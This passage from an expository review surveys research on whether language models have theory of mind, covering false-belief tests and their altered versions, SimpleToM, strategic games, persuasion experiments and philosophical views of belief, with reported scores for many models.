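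That control isn't enough, because a model could still get every belief question right by repeating the label. True-belief versions catch this. In these, the character's belief is correct, either because the label is accurate or because John stays in the room while Mark moves the cat. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to include them: a model that fails even the true-belief version may not have understood the story.

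Researchers can detect a model that simply favors one word over the other by reversing the story, so that the bag contains chocolate and is labeled "popcorn". *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Anne will look in the kitchen, but a model could give that answer simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

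Kosinski's first set contained only false-belief stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for the version published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks by hand so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4, the best of 11 models, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models as a by-product of training, or the standard tests don't measure it in people.

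### Sam and the see-through bag

Ullman replied to the first version within weeks. He made small edits to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers. In one, he made the bag out of transparent plastic and removed the statement that Sam can't see inside. The bag is still labeled "chocolate", and Sam still reads the label.

A reader who keeps track of Sam's belief would reason that she can see the popcorn, because the plastic is clear and she is close enough to read the label. She therefore believes the bag is full of popcorn, whatever the label says. But a shortcut that works on the original story is to give the word on the label as Sam's belief. This ignores the clear plastic, so here it leads to "chocolate". GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 95% to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn".

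The model's answers about Sam were also inconsistent. It had her believing that the bag held chocolate, but delighted with it because she loved eating popcorn. It favoured popcorn by 58% to 36% when it completed the passage about what she loves eating. Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" for this question too, but he corrected the result after finding that an extra space in the prompt had changed the answer.

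He made eight such changes, four to each story. The percentages are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave its answer about what the character believes.

| Change to the story | Answer from tracking the belief | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | neither | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
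| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| The cat is in a glass chest, then a clear plastic box | box | chest, 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

Some of the eight are better tests than others. If Sam can neither see into the bag nor read, the story gives her no reason to believe either thing, so no single word is right and the model's mistake is being confident. A reader could take the last change as a hint that the cat has moved again, because Ullman's text adds that John and Mark don't know what happened in the room while they were away. Otherwise this change looks like the simplest, since Mark put the cat in the box himself. When the question was where Mark would *look*, GPT-3.5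 was nearly undecided, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

Ullman thought that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has scored over 99%, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's view that we must either credit models with theory of mind or give up the tests, because people judge minds partly by what they know about how the behaviour came about. A recorded message that wishes everyone a nice day doesn't deserve a reply, though the same words from a person would. Children receive far less text than a language model and probably work differently, so a test that provides good evidence about a child can provide poor evidence about a model.

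### Better at the originals, worse at the changes

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended hints from its owner. The researchers ran 15 models on six sets of social-reasoning questions, and none did well on all six. They also wrote altered versions of Kosinski's stories and true-belief versions of the ones about mislabelled containers.

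GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same changes. When the question was about the character who had moved the object, the older model scored 93.8% and GPT-4 scored 68.8%. The set has only 73 stories about moved objects, divided among the originals and four kinds of change, but a drop from about 70% to 0% is too large to be due to chance.

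The older model's higher scores on the changed stories don't show that it understood belief better. In all four kinds of change, the character's belief is true, so a model can answer correctly by naming where the object really is. The same habit fails on the original stories, where GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors. The older model could have scored higher on the changed stories because it had learned Sally's plot less thoroughly than GPT-4, which may have applied the plot where it didn't belong. The two scores are evidence about understanding only when taken together, and Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing questions so that a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

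True-belief stories can also have a shortcut. Most GPT models did well on those about containers, but the true contents were usually the last thing mentioned, so a model could pass by repeating the last item.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might predict a false belief where there is none. People seldom write down what is obvious, so the training data probably contains few stories in which someone sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead the chatbots to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that no longer matters. Hu and colleagues add that the problem comes partly from turning a scene into text. Someone watching Sam with the bag can ignore the label, but a reader assumes that the writer had a reason to mention it. One of the altered stories introduces a false label with "yet, confusingly",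 which leads the reader to expect a confused character before any character has appeared.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that people would find the changes trivial, as did Shapira and colleagues. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on several tests, running each model through every test in 15 separate chats. The people and all three models were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. The GPT models again did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, but the 757 people who took that part also failed on half of the changes.

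The people still did significantly better than the models. But the human failures undermine the idea that anyone who understands belief will pass. They also undermine the rule Shapira and colleagues propose, that a model failing even one such task has no general theory of mind, because the same rule would imply that many adults have none either.

A wrong answer about the transparent bag might come from sticking to the familiar plot or failing to picture the scene, rather than from failing to understand belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

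GPT-4's scores in the stress test fit this explanation fairly well. It got no questions right when the reader had to picture clear plastic or a cat sitting on top of a box, but it scored 83.3% when somebody told the character that the object had moved. Its mistakes about the character who moved the object are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 got nearly a third of those questions wrong, even though no one has to picture anything unusual to see that Mark knows where he put the cat.

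How far the missing inference excuses the models' errors is also debatable. Knowing that light passes through clear plastic is a matter of physics, but knowing that people believe what they see is one of the most basic parts of understanding minds. A useful control would ask whether Sam can see the popcorn before asking what she believes. A model that says she can't has misread the scene, while one that says she can but still answers "chocolate" has failed to infer her belief from what she sees, which is what the story was meant to test.

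Strachan and colleagues found a different kind of failure in stories about tactless remarks. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her visiting friend Lisa tells her that they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, though the expected answer is no. Across all such stories, only two of the GPT models' 349 answers were that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more *likely* that the speaker knew or didn't, GPT-4 got every story right. It had apparently inferred what the speaker probably knew, but hadn't given that as a definite answer to the original question.

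LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, outscored the human participants on the original question, with a perfect score in all but one run. The researchers then wrote new stories in which the speaker evidently did know, and others that gave no indication either way. The answers of people and both GPT models varied between versions, but LLaMA2-70B's did not, and in every version it reported that somebody had said something offensive. Its high score on the original question probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, which was always correct in that test.

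### New wording and new plots

Sally's story appears in textbooks, papers and web pages, so models have certainly read it many times. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic but different objects and characters, and the models did almost perfectly on these too, so they can't have been reciting a memorised text. They might still have learned the plot, in which somebody puts something down, leaves, and comes back to look in the wrong place.

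*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program that generates random but consistent stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on the classic Sally story. On random stories of the same length (five events), they scored 75% and 87% respectively. Memorisation of the Sally plot is a likely cause of the gap, though stories of equal length are not always equally hard. Sally has an obvious reason to come back for her toy, while the characters in the random stories move around without one.

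A revised version with newer models uses stories that run to 100 events and asks harder questions, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. Each belief question is paired with a question about the world that has the same answer, such as where Alice went after Bob and Charlie were in a room with her. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4, tested in March 2026 and since superseded, is two years newer than GPT-4, but their scores on belief questions differed by only nine points. Twelve students averaged 96% on belief questions about stories from the same program.

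The matching question is easier because it specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, the model has to work out for itself that Bob's view depends on the last time he saw the others together. Working that out is a large part of understanding belief, so the gap is some evidence that the models can't do it or don't do it reliably. But the models also failed in other ways. In a closer look at three models, GPT-4 often answered that it didn't have enough information, much as it had with Lisa's curtains, and R1 often ran out of space while retelling the story. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to name the first room in which two characters had met, which is a real mistake about who saw what.

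A company can update a model on the new stories it failed, so even a good set doesn't stay new. Hu and colleagues call this training away. They compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds an entry each time it gets one wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. Ullman anticipated the problem and apologised in a footnote for making future researchers' work harder by publishing his stories. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed, since nobody can quietly update those between tests.

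### Forty-one open models and 613 people

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on stories the team had written for an earlier study. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is.

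There are 12 such stories in 16 versions each, which makes 192 passages. David is either away or present when someone moves the wine, and the last sentence is about either where he "thinks" it is or where he "looks for" it. The researchers also mentioned each place twice and varied which place came first and which came last, so no simple rule about word order can do well. A model that always names the place where the wine started gets exactly half of the passages right, though it would have had a perfect score on Kosinski's first set.

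To score a model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two places:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 60% and "fridge" 30%, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive result means the model gives "garage" the higher probability, which is correct if David was away. If he was there, the result should be negative.

Only 14 of the 41 models reliably answered differently depending on whether the character had seen the move. On average the models were right 56.4% of the time, little better than guessing. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5%. The 613 people, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The team tested seven more models separately, most of them with 70 billion weights or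 more. All seven answered differently depending on what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4%. Rewording the stories as questions, which suit chatbots better than unfinished sentences, raised the average by less than three points.

The researchers wanted to know how much of people's behaviour the statistics of text could explain. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* sets out the reasoning. If a language model's preferences fully predicted people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce people's understanding of belief. If what David saw helped predict people's answers even after allowing for the model's preferences, people would seem to draw on something more, such as experience outside language or an inborn ability. What David saw did help predict their answers, whichever of the 41 models was used. David's presence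 also made a larger difference in people than in any model.

The verb gave a different result. Both people and models were more likely to choose the place where the wine had started when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for". (The study did not compare "thinks" with "knows".) The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, so text statistics are enough in principle to explain it.

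The two effects differ in what a model would have to learn from text. People often write "David thinks it is in the garage" when it may well not be, since a writer who was sure would more likely say that David knows it. A model can therefore learn from many sentences to associate the single word "thinks" with doubtful or false claims. But no single word shows what David saw. His belief is false because Marta moves the wine while he is out getting snacks. If she moved it before he left, the story could use the same words and his belief would be true, so a reader has to work out who was where and when. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

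The study shows that these models had not learned enough from text, even though they were trained on far more of it than any person reads. It does not show that text could never be enough. Accuracy rose with model size, so a larger model might close the gap. The researchers left out the strongest closed models because nobody outside the companies knows what went into them.

### The same answers or the same computation?

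Kosinski and Ullman disagreed more about what a model must do to count as having theory of mind than about the results. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two standards. The first requires a model to give the answers that people give, and the second also requires it to reach them by the same kind of computation that people use. Most of the favourable studies apply the first standard, while the altered stories are attempts to apply the second.

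Their example is the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches its own head. An engineer could build a robot whose only rule is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be good for chimpanzees or children. Similarly, a model could pass Sally's test in a way that nobody considered when designing it for children.

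Hu and colleagues favour testing whether a model uses the same computation as people. Researchers can't check this without knowing what computation people use, and psychologists don't agree on that. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, and use it to reason backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it. They may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgement.

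The standard may also be too strict. A pocket calculator multiplies, even though it doesn't do so the way a schoolchild does. The lookup table fails on any sum nobody has entered, and new plots can expose the same flaw in a model without settling whether the model works as people do. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach. They acknowledge Kosinski's control stories but want models tested the way researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time, including learned associations, and building a case from many experiments.

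Researchers can study the computation itself by looking inside the model for signs that it keeps track of characters' beliefs, or by inferring a strategy from a long series of choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (August 2026) took the second approach in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using two games instead of stories. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns points by anticipating the employer, which was a program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds.

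The researchers then asked which of several strategies best predicted each group's choices. The simplest is to repeat whatever has worked before. A player can also track what the employer tends to do, or go further and consider how the employer will react to the player's own choices. Some models played a second time and were told to predict the employer's move before choosing.

| Player | Points per round | Best-fitting strategy |
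|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | considers the employer's reaction |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | considers the employer's reaction |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | repeats what paid off |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict | 0.556 | considers the employer's reaction |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | repeats what paid off |
| DeepSeek, told to predict | 0.502 | tracks the employer's past moves |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict | 0.448 | considers the employer's reaction |

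GPT-5 matched people in both its score and its apparent strategy without being told to predict anything. But the best-fitting strategy is only the best of those tested. When the researchers simulated GPT-5 with its fitted strategy, the simulation changed its choice in about 43% of rounds, while the real GPT-5 did so in 53%. The fit was much worse for GPT-4.1 without the instruction to predict. The simulated player worked in 59% of rounds and the real one in 5%. A good fit evidently doesn't require a correct view of the opponent either, since Gemini's choices with the instruction fitted the most sophisticated strategy even though its stated predictions of the employer's moves were right less than half the time.

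The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters for the three moves because models have biases about the usual words. GPT-5 outscored people against each of three programs. Its results improved as the programs grew more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. In this game, the best-fitting strategies for people and GPT-5 differed. People seemed to keep revising their estimate of how deeply the opponent was reasoning, whereas a simpler account of reasoning about the opponent's next move fitted GPT-5 better. The difference is slight, because the account that best fitted people predicted GPT-5's choices just as accurately as the simpler one and ranked lower only because it is more complicated.

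Games avoid the problem of memorised plots, but they bring back an older problem, which is that a player can succeed without attributing a belief to anyone. The human players thought they were playing another person, but every opponent was a program following fixed rules. A player could win by learning those rules, just as an observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict where a hungry person will look without considering what that person believes.

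## From naming a belief to predicting what the believer will do

A belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. Sally looks in the basket because she wants the chocolate and believes it is there. If she had come back for her umbrella, she would have had the same belief but no reason to look in the basket. Someone who understands belief in the ordinary sense can reason from a person's beliefs and desires to an action, or back from the action to the belief that explains it.

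Psychologists distinguish explicit theory of mind, the ability to say what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does. Sally's story doesn't necessarily test either ability. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that a reader can answer the usual question, where Sally will look, from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering what she believes or wants.

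### Mary and the mouldy Pringles

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates the two abilities by asking a model three questions about the same story. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying, if she did, was reasonable. Nobody can see into a Pringles can, so the correct answers are that she isn't aware, she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

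The test has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and secrets on locked phones. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept those that three human checkers all accepted. The stories don't say who is unaware of what, so the reader has to infer it. Each question has two options, which means that guessing would score about 50%. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

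| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The first four models date from 2024. Gu and colleagues later added DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which came out in 2025. GPT-5 scored about 20 points lower than o1-preview on both applied questions. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5 too, so the table shows how models did up to 2025.

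A score of 10% can't come from guessing, so Llama must have called the purchase unreasonable nearly every time, presumably because the story had told it about the mould. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in its written reasoning about another story, in which a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to choose whether the neighbour would offer to help or would keep away and call animal control. Told to think step by step, it considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, and chose animal control, even though the neighbour had no reason to suspect anything.

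Part of the gap may come from the word "reasonable" in the test, which can mean either sensible given what Mary knew or a good idea, and buying mouldy chips is not a good idea. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, so this ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

The other weakness is that the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that answered "no" to every yes-or-no question would score 100% on awareness and 0% on reasonableness. A similar habit may explain why the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 91.8% on awareness while the version with 3 billion scored 62.1%. Adding stories in which Mary has already opened the can would reveal such a habit. But neither weakness affects the question about what Mary will do, on which most of the large models still scored at least 30 points lower than on awareness.

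### Missing ability or unused ability?

Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour or reasonableness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on reasonableness from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o also improved on behaviour, from 49.5% to 82.8%, but reached only 42.2% on reasonableness. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left all three models they tested below 40% on reasonableness.

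In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, took this further with three small open-weight models. They define the gap as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Saxena and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B by taking the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer. Its accuracy was 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on reasonableness. The two applied scores average about 27.5%, about 72 points below the awareness score. Gu and colleagues had scored the same model at 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the testing procedure as well as the model.

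They compared several kinds of help. One was the reminder. Another was a worked example, meaning a question about behaviour from the same family of scenarios, shown with its right answer. The third was brief retraining, in which they used such an example to adjust a small set of added weights in three steps, and then reset those weights before the next question. Llama 3.1 8B's scores, in per cent, were as follows:

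| Help given | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Worked example | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Brief retraining | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder and brief retraining | 69.7 | 33.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the reminder. The worked example helped about as much with behaviour but made judgments of reasonableness worse, perhaps because it showed the model how to answer only one of the two kinds of question. Without help, GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 100% on awareness and 3.1% on reasonableness, very close to the scores of a model that always answers in the negative. Worked examples raised its reasonableness score to 26.8%, still far below chance.

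Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations of the gap. The models may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unless the prompt brings it out. The reminder supports the second explanation, since it contains only what the model had already produced. But the difficult step may be noticing that Mary's ignorance affects what she does next, and the reminder makes that step unnecessary.

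Gains from worked examples and retraining are weaker evidence still, because both give the model right answers, which it can learn from without getting better at reasoning about minds. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, made models with up to 3 billion weights accurate on theory-of-mind tests while their written reasoning became short and less meaningful. A model with 7 billion weights did learn to write out who believed what.

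The remaining failures don't establish a missing ability either. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a test with five-episode stories and questions about how a character's mental states change. They gave the models a table of the correct mental states for each episode, but Qwen 2.5 7B still answered only 42.2% of all questions correctly and Llama 22.0%. Guessing would score about 14%. A missing ability could explain these scores, but so could trouble with long prompts and seven or eight answer options. On OpenToM, another story test, the gap was never larger than 8.5 points, so even these three models don't always show a large gap.

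All three models are small, with between 7 and 20 billion weights, and Saxena and colleagues leave open what happens in larger models. GPT-5's scores show that at least one leading model of 2025 still had a wide gap, but we can't infer from either study how today's leading models would do.

### Fruit in a box and films at a festival

A model might predict behaviour correctly by using a separate rule for each kind of situation. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model instead has a single account of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. It would have to apply this account in different settings, and use it both to predict actions and to infer beliefs and desires from them. The account didn't have to be the one people use. They ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

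In the first setting, Jason stands in a corner of a room beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents, Jason's beliefs about them and the fruits he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. He should cross the room only if he believes that the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does. That requires him to dislike one of the fruits (two of the three possible sets of tastes), believe that the box holds only that fruit (one in three) and believe that the basket holds the other (two in three). This happens in 4 cases out of 27, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time.

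The second setting is a film festival in a country whose language the character doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Every case in the first setting has an exact counterpart in the second.

In both settings, a formula that combined beliefs, desires and costs fitted GPT-4o's predictions better than formulas that left one of these out, though the fit was worse for the films. An ordinary benchmark would count this as success, but Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's answers about the fruit predicted its answers about the corresponding films. If GPT-4o used the same account of behaviour in both settings, the correlation should be close to 1. It was 0.48 for predicted actions. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs or desires from an action, the correlation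 was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both at once.

GPT-4o therefore treated beliefs fairly similarly in the two settings, but not desires. The correlation of 0.48 for actions may look worse than it is. If a model chose the nearer option 85% of the time in each setting, that correlation would mean its choices matched in 87% of cases, compared with about 75% by chance. This is only an illustration, because Muchovej and colleagues correlated probabilities, not choices. Actions may also differ because one setting involves walking and the other waiting. Somebody might walk 50 steps for an orange but not wait an hour and a half for a romance film. The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to excuse, because a person who passes up the nearer option presumably wants something that the other one offers, whether it is fruit or a film.

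The last test compared the two directions within a setting. If GPT-4o's predictions and inferences come from the same account, its inference about what Jason believes should follow from its own predictions by Bayes's rule:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

Suppose a model predicts that Jason, who likes only apples, will walk to the basket only if he thinks the box is full of oranges. When told that he walked to the basket, the model should infer that he thinks this. GPT-4o's inferences did not match its predictions well. In a more lenient test, Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred and checked whether it predicted the action that the belief or desire was supposed to explain. It again fell short of the near-perfect score they required. They describe its predictions and inferences as unrelated, but a less than perfect score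 can't support a claim that strong. They expected other models to do no better, but tested only GPT-4o.

### Changing what someone believes

Causal understanding can also help change what people do by changing what they believe. Moore and colleagues built a game around this called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all the effects and the target knows only some, and the two may value the effects differently.

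In one example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes fast development and safety. If it learns that A will speed up development and that C will make models less safe, it switches to A. If the persuader also reveals everything about B, the target will prefer B. To win, the persuader must therefore choose which facts to reveal and which to withhold based on what the target knows and wants.

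The target in the first experiments was a program that always chose the best proposal by its own values. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other the persuader had to ask. People won 29% of games when they had to ask, 11 points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the information was visible, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

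In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated this with OpenAI's later model o3 and then replaced the program with people. Some played a role with values the researchers assigned, and others chose according to their own views. The table gives the percentage of games each kind of persuader won.

| Target | People, states hidden | o3, states hidden | People, states shown | o3, states shown |
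|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Person playing a role | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Person with own views | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

When the program's states were hidden, o3 did no better against it than a persuader who reveals facts at random. On average, o3 stated 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people stated 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. o3 seems to have revealed too many facts before finding out what the target needed to hear.

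Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference between two kinds of understanding. They think people have a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 has learned only which statements about minds go with which behaviour. They list other possible explanations, including weak planning over many steps, poor memory for what has been said, and confusion caused by a target that offers so little.

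The earlier study gives some reason to take these other explanations seriously. When Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking for information and revealing it, the model won 80% of games with hidden states, about the same share as when it could see them. That version had only 20 games, but a model with no usable idea of how beliefs and desires lead to choices should not have won so many. A hint to ask questions had helped much less. It is also puzzling that people did slightly worse when they could see the target's states, because a good causal model of the target should be most useful when its beliefs and values are known.

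o3 did much better against human targets. The two differences between o3 and human persuaders with hidden states are too small to be statistically reliable, but with the states on display o3 was clearly better. The 94% comes from just 18 games, and the researchers had to discard more than half of all games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit his or her values. Human targets often revealed what they wanted without being asked. They could also do the persuader a favour when two proposals seemed equally good, which the program never did.

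To find out how much this mattered, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the role-playing games with hidden states, it would have sided with the persuader only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a human or o3. Success in persuading people is therefore poor evidence that a human or a model is planning around their beliefs.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues removed the conversation in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026). The model had to bring about a set of beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about her chocolate, for example, it had to let her see the chocolate in the basket, send her away and then move the chocolate. Harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once. Each of the 600 tasks had a matching version in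 which the model read a story and answered questions about the same beliefs.

GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks that required action and was the only one of six models to outscore people. The comparison group was 40 people recruited online who had passed two simple tasks of the same kind. Inducing a false belief was harder than inducing a true one for people and models alike. In the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the four stronger models had these success rates, in per cent:

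| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |

GPT-5 would have looked like the weakest of the four models to a researcher who saw only their answers to questions. Its failures at answering also did little to predict its failures at acting. It completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

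GPT-5's success doesn't contradict o3's failure at MindGames, because the tasks require different abilities. Slater's characters go wherever the model sends them and have no desires, so the task requires understanding how what people see affects what they believe, but not how their beliefs and desires affect what they choose. The model also has full information from the start. GPT-5 was slightly less consistent than people across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. The standard deviation of its success rate on false beliefs was about four percentage points, compared with about two for people.

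### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they measure only whether a model can predict another agent's behaviour. They call this ability literal theory of mind and contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. We take for granted that people will use their predictions of what a partner will do, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody should assume this of language models.

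Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move for 100 rounds. If that move is Rock, a player should soon notice and keep playing Paper. The researchers measured how far a model fell short of the best possible reply:

regret per round = (best possible total reward − actual total reward) / number of rounds

A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Playing at random earns 0 on average and the best reply earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time, yet its regret was 0.857. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.119. A basic learning program that keeps a table of past results had a regret of 0.083.

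Even when the researchers put the prediction of the opponent's next move into the prompt, the newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238, nearly three times that of the table. These models evidently had trouble working out the best move from the payoffs and a long record of earlier rounds, which is a general difficulty with using information.

That makes the experiment better evidence about benchmarks than about theory of mind. A player can win without attributing a belief to anyone, as in the rock-paper-scissors games that Sohail and colleagues used, and the table that beat Llama did so. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They use "theory of mind" to describe a behaviour and don't require a player to represent anyone's mental states.

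Later models do better at adapting, as GPT-5 did against Sohail and colleagues' less predictable programs. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and its results were the reverse of Llama's. Against an opponent that always made the same move, its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the table's, but it predicted that move correctly just 63.7% of the time and would have done much worse if it had acted on its predictions. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret rose to 0.906, close to that of random play.

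## What philosophical accounts of belief say about language models

A model can recognise that a user believes the capital of Australia is Sydney. Whether the model itself believes the capital is Canberra is a separate question. Several philosophers have argued that a system could store that fact and state it on request without believing anything.

### The library and the invented name

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. They first defend it against the objection that models, unlike printing presses, write sentences nobody has written before.

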